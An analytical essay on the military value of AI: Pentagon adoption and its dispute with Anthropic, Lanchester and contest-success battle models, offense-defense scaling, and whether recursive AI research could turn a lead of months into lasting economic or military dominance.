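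The Department says that its staff have cut many tasks "from months to days". The military value depends on what people do with the time they save. An officer who finishes a report to Congress three weeks early could help a drone unit fight better by spending those weeks training it, but not by writing three more reports. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, reports that a special task force is working with units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to fit AI into their work.

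Most of this work may also not require the best model. To save scarce computing power, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, wants to match the size of the model to the job. If a small model can summarise a supply report well enough, using a frontier model adds cost but little benefit.

### The dispute with Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), by the West Point law professor Scott Sullivan, says that American forces reportedly used Claude less than 24 hours later, as they began the war with Iran. The military apparently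 could not change the software its staff relied on nearly as fast as the government could make a political decision.

In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic as a risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

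Meanwhile, the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic was not among the eight companies that agreed in May to deploy their technology on classified networks. GenAI.mil offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon was well placed to switch because in mid-2025 it had signed separate contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Steckler notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced criticism and resignations after they signed contracts without the limits that Anthropic had demanded.

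Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models have scored within a few points of each other on general tests, so replacing Claude may not reduce performance much. But those scores aren't enough to predict how well a replacement would work inside Maven, where staff had arranged their work around Claude. A good comparison would give the same staff the same targets with each model and measure their time and mistakes, along with the weeks spent on new security approvals and retraining. When the leading models are this close, the approvals and retraining could easily set a force back more than the difference between the models.

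### Is the military adopting AI too quickly?

Sullivan thinks rapid adoption is the greater danger. Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe AI as a normal technology, expect it to spread slowly because companies fear lawsuits, wasted money and damage to their reputations. They make an exception for military AI, which they say needs deeper analysis. Sullivan argues that military AI is an "abnormal" technology because the pressures that restrain companies are weaker in armed forces or even encourage faster adoption.

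One reason is rivalry, because armed forces that wait for a new tool to prove itself, as a hospital can, may face an enemy already using it. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy explicitly treats delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Failures also largely harm people outside the military, since taxpayers pay for failed projects and civilians may die in mistaken strikes. Secrecy makes mistakes harder for outsiders to discover. A judge may notice when a chatbot invents a legal case, but nobody outside the military can check most of the targets that an AI system recommends.

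Sullivan's most striking example is Israel's war in Gaza, where AI tools helped raise the number of targets identified from 50 a year to 100 a day, about 730 times as many. The accuracy of those systems is unknown and hotly debated. His legal point holds even if every target was lawful, because military law weighs the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike. If each lawful strike would kill two civilians, 100 strikes would kill 200 and 1,000 would kill 2,000, without any single strike breaking the rule.

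Steckler and Sullivan can both be right, because buying software is different from reorganising a force. The Pentagon gave millions of people access to a chatbot within months, while the Army spent more than a decade on a drone that didn't suit its helicopters. Cuts to weapons testing support Sullivan's concern about safeguards. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its testing office to reduce its staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. Such cuts might bring new systems into service sooner, but Steckler argues that soldiers won't use equipment they don't trust.

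Sullivan may underestimate how quickly combat exposes failure. A soldier who flies a bad drone notices its faults immediately, even though secrecy hides them from the public. This feedback works best for simple weapons in a long war, and much less well for a targeting system, whose users may never learn who was in the building they struck.

### Why the gains may come late and then quickly

Electricity shows how a slow start can precede a large gain. Industrial generators appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s, according to Ding and Dafoe. Factories had relied on one large steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing that engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The main benefits came only after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories.

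Military electrification also took decades. Early uses included searchlights, which were around in the 1870s, and the electric firing of guns. Some of these were only slightly better than the alternatives. By the First World War, navies depended on radio, and British listeners tracked German ships and broke their codes, which few people in the 1870s would have predicted. Ding and Dafoe cite an assessment that radio intelligence was the most important single factor in defeating German submarines.

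This pattern could mislead someone measuring the returns from AI. Suppose, for example, that the value a force gets from AI equals the capability of its models multiplied by the share of its units that have reorganised to use them. Capability rises by one point a year, from 1 in the first year to 10 in the tenth. The share of reorganised units stays at 5% for six years, then rises by 20 percentage points a year to reach 85% in the tenth.

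The value rises from 0.05 in the first year to 0.3 in the sixth and 8.5 in the tenth. Most of the rise comes from reorganisation, and the value would still have reached 5.1 if the models had stopped improving after the sixth year. The last four steps in capability appear to add about 33 times as much as the first five, although every step was the same size, so an observer might wrongly conclude that the models had crossed a threshold. Someone who looked only at the first six years could make the opposite mistake and decide that better models were almost useless.

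Armed forces will probably not take fifty years to benefit from AI. GenAI.mil reached more than half of the Pentagon's staff in ten months, and a software update doesn't need new wiring or buildings. But drones and other equipment still need factories, and the history of electricity can't show how long those changes will take.

Armed forces can try to benefit sooner by preparing before the models are ready. Sean Lavelle, a Navy engineer writing for the Modern War Institute, recommends building flexible factories, test ranges, satellite links and drones with upgradable software now. He cites the P-51 Mustang, a fighter that at first had poor range and altitude performance. After pilots reported the problem, engineers fitted a better engine, and the improved aircraft changed the air war. If a force already had 100,000 suitable drones, one software update could improve them all within days,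 and the return on that update would be very large.

Preparing for the wrong future can leave a force worse off than waiting. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) describes how the US Army reorganised itself in the 1950s around battlefield nuclear weapons, which proved politically unusable. The new units were too small for long battles, and for nearly a decade the change left the Army less ready to fight. In the early 2000s the Army began to redesign its forces around automated and uncrewed systems that never matured, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Plummer wants the Pentagon to use AI now for intelligence analysis, supply and administration, but to delay reorganising around it until it is reliable in combat.

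Plummer and Lavelle both want better networks and more testing, which would be useful whatever form AI takes. They differ over how much to build before the software works. Lavelle would reduce the risk by buying cheap equipment with a short life, so that a wrong guess costs less. Even so, 100,000 drones with today's chips would gain nothing from a new model too large to run on those chips.

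## How does an opponent's response change the returns?

Even with the right drones and software, a force's gains depend on how its enemy responds. A model that lets a fighter aircraft spot its target from twice as far away gives a large advantage against a pilot who can't see that far, but very little against one whose aircraft carries the same model. An enemy can also respond to better software by buying more aircraft, which may be cheaper than matching the software.

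### How many aircraft is quality worth?

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for a battle in which everyone on one side can fire at everyone on the other. Suppose A aircraft meet B enemy aircraft. Each of the A aircraft shoots down enemies at a rate α, and each of the B aircraft at a rate β, so α and β measure quality. The losses are then

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA.

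Dividing one equation by the other gives αA dA = βB dB. Integrating this shows that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle. If αA² is larger at the start, side A will still have aircraft when side B has none. A force's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why people call this the square law.

A larger force has two advantages, because it fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. Airminded's *The air strategist as business guru* (2006) gives the example of an army of 500 that is evenly matched with another army of 500 but comfortably defeats two armies of 250 if it meets them one after the other. It would have about 433 soldiers left after the first battle and 354 after the second.

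The January 2026 RAND report by Burdette and six colleagues applies this law to aircraft flown by AI. In the example ScienceBlog describes, one side has 300 fighters, each nine times as lethal as an enemy aircraft, and the other has 950 simpler ones. Their strengths are 9 × 300² = 810,000 and 950² = 902,500, so the side with the simpler aircraft wins. At first, the smaller side shoots down 2.8 aircraft for each one it loses. By the time it has lost all 300, the larger side has lost 646 and has 304 left.

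A ninefold advantage in quality makes up for only a threefold disadvantage in numbers, because the disadvantage that quality can offset grows with its square root. The table shows what happens if better software keeps improving the 300 fighters while the enemy stays the same.

| Quality of each fighter | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The 950 | 304 |
| 10 | The 950 | 50 |
| 11 | The 300 | 89 |
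| 12 | The 300 | 122 |
| 20 | The 300 | 212 |

Raising quality from 10 to 11 turns defeat into victory, and each further step saves fewer aircraft than the last. The number of enemy aircraft determines where this threshold lies. If the enemy bought another 150, the fighters would need a quality above 13 to win. A developer who saw only the battle results might wrongly conclude that the software itself had crossed a threshold.

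### Where the nine-to-one ratio comes from

ScienceBlog reports that the German Me 262, the first jet fighter in service, had roughly a nine-to-one advantage in lethality over the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft, but that three Mustangs for every Me 262 would have been enough to overcome it. The RAND team suggests that nine to one is probably about the best any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent of similar standing.

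Battles like those of 1945 are a poor test of one aircraft against another. Zimmer recounts that on 18 March, Me 262s met more than 1,220 Allied bombers and scores of Mustangs on their way to Berlin, and used air-to-air rockets in combat for the first time. The losses on such a day reflect the surprise of a new weapon, the slowness of bombers and the number of aircraft on each side, as well as the quality of the jet. Under the square law, jets that are outnumbered three to one and shoot down three enemies for each loss are nine times as good as the enemy aircraft, not three times, so an analyst who miscounts the losses or the aircraft present will get the wrong ratio.

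One aircraft also can't establish a ceiling. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* discusses an American advantage over Chinese aircraft of 27 to 1, three times RAND's limit. China would need about 5.2 times as many aircraft to match it. If China improved its own aircraft until the ratio fell to 12 to 1, it would need only 3.5 times as many. According to the article, the choice would probably depend on which is cheaper, and China doesn't have to reach parity in quality because it can make up the difference with more aircraft.

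### AI can also increase numbers

An aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat or life support, and nobody has to spend years learning to fly it. According to ScienceBlog, RAND expects air forces to treat such aircraft more like missiles, storing them for years and testing them occasionally. RAND estimates that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20, so 950 robotic fighters would cost as much as 202 J-20s.

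If an air force spends a budget M on aircraft that have quality q and cost c each, its strength under the square law is

q × (M/c)².

Halving the price therefore adds as much strength as quadrupling the quality. This could make the returns to AI capability very uneven. The first model that can fly a simple, cheap aircraft without a pilot might multiply an air force's strength several times over. The next model, which flies the same aircraft a little better, would raise only the aircraft's quality.

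The US Air Force has already begun to buy on this logic. It aims to field thousands of uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft, commanded by pilots in crewed fighters, according to CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. But an air force fights only with the aircraft it has over the battle, and its inventory can be many times larger. For that reason, CSBA's *No Dominant Strategy* compares 15 ways of basing these aircraft in a modeled war over Taiwan. Suppose the 950 simple aircraft come from distant bases and can each spend three hours a day over the battle, while the 300 fighters can each spend six. On average, 119 simple aircraft then face 75 fighters, and the fighters win with a strength of about 51,000 against 14,000.

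Many small units also give a commander more ways to divide a force. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) studied a game in which two sides distribute their forces among several battlefields and the larger force on each battlefield wins it. A side with many small units could exploit an opponent whose few large units couldn't be divided as finely. For example, a side with two units of strength three can't defend three battlefields at once, so an enemy with six units of strength one can send one to the empty battlefield and four to another, and win two of the three. The advantage shrank as both forces grew, because a side with dozens of large units can distribute them finely enough. It persisted at any size when units had several kinds of capability and the battlefields required different ones.

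### When the square law fails

The square law applies only when everyone can fight at once. In hand-to-hand combat, soldiers at the back have to wait, so strength is quality multiplied by numbers rather than by their square. By that rule, the 300 fighters have a strength of 2,700 against the enemy's 950, and they would destroy the whole enemy force while losing only about 106 aircraft.

Real battles often fall in between. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay study versions of Lanchester's battle in which a side can deploy only part of its force and keeps the rest in reserve. Suppose only 300 of the 950 aircraft can fight at a time, because more would collide or get in one another's line of fire, and reserves replace each loss. The fighters would win with about 190 left. Software that let all 950 share the same airspace would reverse the result without improving any individual aircraft.

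Past air combat gives reason to doubt Lanchester's law in RAND's example. Losses in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific air war and the Korean War don't fit the law, and air forces gained no advantage in concentrated firepower by massing their aircraft. Pilots in those wars had to find an enemy by eye and get close enough to hit it. Drones that share sensor data and fire from long range might fit Lanchester's assumptions better, but no air forces have fought such a battle on a large scale.

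The equations also leave out reinforcements and everything else that makes an army fight well. Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Trump's Pivot to Putin* that quantity generally determines the odds in a war, but that many smaller armies have won against those odds, especially better-trained ones. Replacing losses matters more in a long war. Peter Layton, a researcher at the Griffith Asia Institute in Australia, describes a war with China in which American industry can't replace combat losses quickly, so America's technological advantage shrinks as the war continues.

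### How much is a small lead worth?

Lanchester's equations have no room for luck, so the stronger side always wins. Economists who study conflict often use a formula that gives each side a chance. If the two sides have strengths a and b, the first wins with probability

aᵐ / (aᵐ + bᵐ).

The exponent m measures how sensitive the result is to a difference in strength.

| m | Chance of winning with a 10% lead | Chance of winning with twice the strength |
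|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% |
| 10 | 72% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 99% | Almost 100% |

If both sides double their strength, each side's chance of winning stays the same, whatever the value of m. Two states could therefore spend heavily on better models, greatly increase their capability, and get no security return. The spending could still be rational for each of them, because a state that stopped improving would lose ground to the other.

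When m is high, most of the gains come near parity. At m = 10, moving from parity to a 10% lead adds 22 percentage points, while moving from twice the enemy's strength to 2.1 times adds less than a tenth of a point. A state well ahead of a weak enemy should therefore expect almost nothing from its next model, but the same improvement could greatly help a state level with a strong enemy.

Luck makes a contest less sensitive to a lead, which keeps m low, because a storm or a lucky shot can decide a single engagement between two similar ships. Repetition makes the overall result more sensitive if the engagements are independent. At m = 1, a side with a 10% lead has a 52.4% chance of winning each engagement, a 68% chance of winning most of 101 engagements and a 93% chance of winning most of 1,001. But the engagements in a war are not independent. They share weather, commanders and intelligence,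 so a single bad assumption can lose hundreds of them.

In the extreme case, the side with the higher score is certain to win, however small its lead. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) uses this rule to model a war over territory. Both sides pay for their strength whether they win or lose, and the attacker's strength also damages the territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100, and each point of the attacker's strength costs 1 and destroys 0.5 of the territory's value. An attacker that wins with 40 points pays 40 and captures territory now worth 80, for a net gain of 40. A defender that stopped at 39 points loses the territory and everything it spent. One more point of strength can decide who gets the territory when the sides are close, but an attacker already far ahead only destroys more of the territory by adding strength.

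The formula makes the result of RAND's battle much less certain. The 950 aircraft have an 11% lead in strength by Lanchester's measure. They would win 53% of the time at m = 1 and 75% at m = 10. Nobody has measured m for a battle between AI-controlled forces.

A lead in AI can also produce a much smaller lead in military strength. If a 10% better model makes the whole force only 1% stronger, because fuel and munitions haven't changed, the chance of winning at m = 10 is 52% rather than 72%. A better model can therefore bring a small return even when the outcome is highly sensitive to relative strength.

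### When more investment helps the attacker first and the defender later

Attackers and defenders usually increase their investment together, and this can change which side has the advantage even if neither gains a lead. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models two very different kinds of attack in which both sides invest more but keep the same ratio of investment. In both models, the attacker's expected success first rises and then falls as investment grows.

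In one model of an invasion, the attacker can break through at several points along a border. The defender doesn't know which ones the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates on a few points, but only a limited number of troops can usefully fight at each. Suppose there are ten points with room for 10,000 attackers at each, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it has to overcome.

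| Troops on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

As both armies grow, the attacker can at first overwhelm more weakly held points along the border. Eventually the defender has enough troops to hold the whole border, and surprise no longer helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe point to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border partly because of their cost. Germany went around them in 1940. Had both countries spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap, and the extra German divisions might not have offset that.

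Their model of cyberattacks follows the same pattern. Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find some at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If each finds 10, the attacker can use 9 on average. If each finds 50, the attacker can use 25, but if each finds 90, the attacker can again use only 9. If both sides used a better AI model to search for flaws, it would favour attackers or defenders depending on how many flaws people could already find.

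The outcome depends heavily on whether both sides find the same flaws and whether the defender repairs them. If both sides use the same model, they may find the same flaws, which favours the defender. If they found the same 50 and the defender repaired them all, the attacker would have none to use. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that many companies will not invest in finding and repairing flaws, in which case the attacker can use everything it finds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools built for defenders can shift the balance in unpredictable ways.

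Garfinkel and Dafoe do not expect every kind of war to eventually favour the defender. Growth in investment will eventually help the defender if a fully defended point is safe and the defender can cover every point by spending enough. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, an average of 2 missiles will get through when 10 interceptors face 10 missiles, and 20 will get through when 100 face 100. Better guidance that raised the rate to 90% would cut those 20 to 10, but 20 would get through again if both sides then doubled their stocks. A ship can't fill the sky with interceptors to stop the rest, because they would interfere with one another.

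Defending drones might manage it, since they can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several enemies in turn. If so, small swarms would favour the attacker and very large ones the defender, and the quality of the coordinating software would help determine the swarm size at which the advantage shifts. Jensen (2026) argues in *The Art of Swarming* that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to mass troops, and that swarms can restore the offensive if commanders have a clear concept for using them. Defenders could still recover later by buying their own swarms, which would be compatible with Jensen's argument.

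Some technologies may favour attackers however good the defender's models become. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that can't find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. It adds that this matters most near a performance ceiling, where a leader's models are hardly better than anyone else's and can't make up for the attacker's natural advantage.

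### How countermeasures wear down an advantage

Enemies who can't match a weapon look for cheaper ways to make it less useful. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, expects AI to make forces harder to hide, which would make camouflage and decoys more valuable. Dispersal works in a similar way. Suppose an air force moves 120 aircraft from 4 bases to 40 airstrips. A targeting model that finds 90% of the sites still exposes 108 aircraft on average, but the attacker must now strike 36 sites instead of three or four. The model can still weaken the air force without helping to hit it, because dispersal requires 40 sets of fuel stores and mechanics. If the aircraft can't assemble before a battle, they also fight in small groups, which greatly reduces their strength under the square law.

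Countermeasures can also increase the return on AI. After visiting Ukraine, Scharre (2024) observed in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that most drones there depended on a radio link to a pilot, so both sides jammed it. AI terminal guidance, which steers the drone to its target when the link fails, would add little without jamming, and it became less valuable once Ukraine had fibre-optic drones, which don't need a radio link.

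Russia has adapted as well. The U.S. Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* reports that a Russian reconnaissance drone, which works alongside the Lancet attack drone, now detects, identifies and tracks targets automatically. Machine vision gives either side less of an advantage once both have it.

The speed of this adaptation affects how a force should introduce a new weapon. Suppose a new guidance system provides 100 points of value a month when every unit has it, and once the enemy has seen it in use, countermeasures remove a tenth of the remaining value each month. A force that keeps the system secret until every unit is ready gets 1,000 points in total. If it sends a handful into combat a year before the rest, the enemy starts adapting early, and the main force gets only about 280. But engineers also learn from early use what is wrong with the system, so secrecy is a poor choice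 for a weapon that doesn't yet work well.

An opponent can also compromise or copy the model itself. ScienceBlog reports RAND's warning that an attacker who compromises an AI system guarding a network gains that system's access. Copying a model may be easier than compromising one. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that, because the Pentagon relies on publicly released frontier models, adversaries can train their own models on the public models' outputs without breaking into the Pentagon's systems.

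## Can a lead in AI become lasting military dominance?

If a rival can copy a model within months, a lead in AI shouldn't last long. The best argument that it could last is that AI can do AI research. Unlike a fighter aircraft, a better model might help to build its own successor, so a developer slightly ahead could extend its lead faster than rivals could copy its models. The last few improvements might then add more military power than all the earlier ones together.

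### From a lead of months to a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this process an "intelligence recursion". They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would take a year.

Suppose one state is six months ahead of its rival when its AI takes over AI research and makes progress ten times as fast. The rival reaches the same point six months later. By then the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace, so the gap in capability has grown tenfold even though the rival is still six months behind.

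Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in such a rapid acceleration "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* collects his predictions, which include superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He expected the resulting military advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

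Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two levels of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have a decisive strategic advantage in the fullest sense, because it could also overcome nuclear deterrence and leave its rivals at its mercy.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that gradual progress in AI, not only a sudden leap, could produce a decisive advantage, according to the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026). In November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors thought that AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially.

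A leader would still have to turn its models into military power before the rival caught up. A six-month lead might be long enough for a cyberattack, but not for a weapon that needs ten years of engineering and production, unless AI also sped up manufacturing and testing.

### How much has AI sped up AI research?

AI already does much of the work in the leading laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). Anthropic estimated in September, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

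Those shares are rising fast, but research doesn't speed up in proportion. If the work that Claude led had once taken 26% of Anthropic's research time, and Claude made it instantaneous, research as a whole would be only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and companies have reasons both to advertise such help and to play it down.

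AI seems to be weakest at inventing new methods. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Newer models may do better, but recursive self-improvement would need AI that invents such methods routinely.

Experiments also need computing power, no matter how many AI researchers a laboratory runs. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If that relationship holds more widely, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a laboratory would need about four times the compute to work twice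 as fast. Recursive self-improvement could still accelerate if better models could learn more from each experiment.

### RAND's model of a widening gap

Sytsma asks under what conditions an early lead in artificial general intelligence would grow without any further luck. He calls this a decisive economic advantage, meaning that the leader's gains compound faster than the follower can catch up. His model compares two blocs and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, their computing hardware, and their other capital, such as factories.

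The gaps affect one another. Better AI is easier to deploy, and wider deployment produces experience that improves the AI. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware and so allows more deployment. The follower narrows the gaps by copying technology, adopting it and building its own data centres.

The simplest version leaves out shortages of hardware. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in deployment, both measured as logarithms, so that zero means the blocs are equal. Once the initial advantage has faded, the gaps change each year by

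change in x = βz − ax,

change in z = ρx − bz.

Here a and b are the rates at which the follower catches up, β is how strongly deployment improves the AI, and ρ is how strongly better AI increases deployment. If a and b are positive, both gaps close when

ab > βρ,

and they widen when βρ is larger than ab. The leader can therefore pull away even if its technology leaks steadily to the follower, as long as the feedback is stronger than the leak. If a is negative, AI progress feeds itself, and the gaps widen whatever the other values are.

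Suppose that without feedback the follower would close a fifth of each gap every year, so a and b are both 0.2. The leader starts with 49% more income than the follower. If capital adjusts quickly, the equations give these results.

| β and ρ | Leader's income relative to the follower's after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.06 times |
| 0.19 | 1.4 times |
| 0.21 | 1.6 times |
| 0.30 | 19 times |
| 0.40 | 3 billion times |

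The dividing line is at 0.20, but the results just above and just below it hardly differ after 20 years, so a government watching the economy could easily fail to notice that it had crossed the line. The last result is absurd, and it shows that the equations become unrealistic when gaps are very large. Sytsma acknowledges that the gap could settle at a large but finite size if the follower caught up faster as it fell further behind.

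Scarce hardware can slow the leader, because it can't deploy AI without chips to run it. But the richer bloc can also buy enough hardware to end its shortage first. If it reinvests enough of its income in hardware, and deployment improves its AI enough, scarcity eventually holds back mainly the follower. When hardware is plentiful but the other kinds of capital adjust slowly, the income gap still widens, though it takes longer.

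### What the simulations depend on

Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of the runs, the blocs converged. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, which requires its income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

The blocs converged in about 20% of runs, whether the initial head start was three months or two years. But with fast capital, a longer head start raised the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%.

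Self-reinforcing AI progress was present in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. This result depends heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so the shares of runs are not forecasts. He let the catch-up rate a vary evenly from 0.30 down to −0.50, so AI progress fed itself from the start in roughly five-eighths of the runs, and none of those could converge. This implies that nearly 80% of the runs with self-reinforcing progress reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. For anyone who doubts that AI progress will feed itself, the model is evidence that extreme dominance is unlikely.

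The lower limit of −0.50 rests on several guesses. Sytsma started from an estimate that automated research would make software progress about four times as fast. He assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI across the economy, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains unavailable to the follower. If only a tenth remained unavailable, the limit would be about −0.2.

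Even with self-reinforcing progress, the runs that reached a 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to get there. That gives the follower time to react, but reacting may not help much. Sytsma tested a strong campaign to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, starting when the leader was five times as rich as the follower. The campaign prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing progress but in only 12% of those with it.

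The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so no task has to wait for a person. This removes the weak links that limited growth in Jones and Tonetti's model. With those weak links, a bloc couldn't become 100 times as rich as an otherwise similar rival until machines did almost everything. Sytsma finds that imperfect substitution doesn't necessarily prevent divergence, though it would probably change when and how it happened. He also assumes that developers keep control of their AI and can deploy it reliably.

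He takes no position on whether economic dominance would bring military dominance. The United States has not found a safe way to disarm North Korea, even though the American economy is hundreds of times larger.

### How rivals catch up

Sytsma's model uses a single number to represent everything that helps the follower copy the leader's technology. In practice, rivals can read published research, download AI models, train on a leading model's outputs or steal the model itself.

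The ideas behind AI spread most easily. The Modern War Institute points out that the physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for most of a century, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because states can deny one another enriched uranium. By contrast, AI developers publish detailed accounts of their methods, and the chips needed to apply them are sold around the world. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside programmers produced improved versions within weeks. A Google engineer then wrote in an internal memo, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI." In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used Western techniques to build a model that rivalled the best American ones, despite having limited computing power.

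Better methods can make up for fewer chips. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a laboratory with 3.5 times less compute than the leader could match the leader's present model in about 14 months. The leader would have a better model by then, but the lag needn't grow if the rival keeps learning the same methods.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can help a rival narrow the gap. But a speaker in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* stressed that it keeps the copier behind the frontier, currently by six to nine months. The same speaker warned that a copier can still become dangerous when its models pass certain thresholds. A state whose model can break into a power grid may not need one as good as its rival's.

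Theft has no such limit, because a rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the leader's model the same day. Parrack calls the American lead illusory for this reason and argues, citing a RAND study, that the laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a state. The leader can also lose time through its own mistakes. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, a large part of a lead only months long.

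Some of these routes may close. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, doubts that China's most powerful models will remain free to download. American laboratories could also stop publishing their methods or keep their best models for internal use. If AI did most of the research, fewer employees would know the important ideas and be able to take them to a competitor. Automating research might therefore widen a lead and also make it harder to copy.

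The choice of measure also affects whether a lead lasts. Fogelson and colleagues prove that, for measures without a ceiling and under fairly general conditions, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Raising compute a thousandfold, from 10^24 operations to 10^27, increases this double logarithm by only about 3%. So on most measures without a ceiling, a leader that keeps increasing its spending faster than its rival can keep some advantage, though that advantage may not matter in a war.

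### How far ahead is the United States?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from a few months to most of a year. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to about two or three. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* gives three to six months for openly available Chinese models and cites a broader Epoch AI estimate of about seven months. The estimates probably differ because they use different models and tests.

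The American lead in computing power is much larger, at about nine to one by Parrack's estimate. A state can use compute to run AI as well as to train it. If China had one unit of compute and put half of it into research, the United States could match that half unit and still have 8.5 of its nine units left to run AI in its economy and armed forces, 17 times as much as China. That could be a great advantage in cyber defence, where more copies of a model can check more software, but it would help less on a battlefield where both sides were short of missiles.

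The compute lead may shrink too. The Modern War Institute notes that in December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, which weakened the export controls that had protected the lead. China also has more than twice America's electricity-generating capacity and is adding to it 15 times as fast. If electricity replaced chips as the scarcest input, the advantage could move to China.

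Governments can badly misjudge a rival's strength. Before 1961, influential Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles. That year, American intelligence counted four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who expect China to win the AI race if America slows down are misjudging China's capabilities in the same way.

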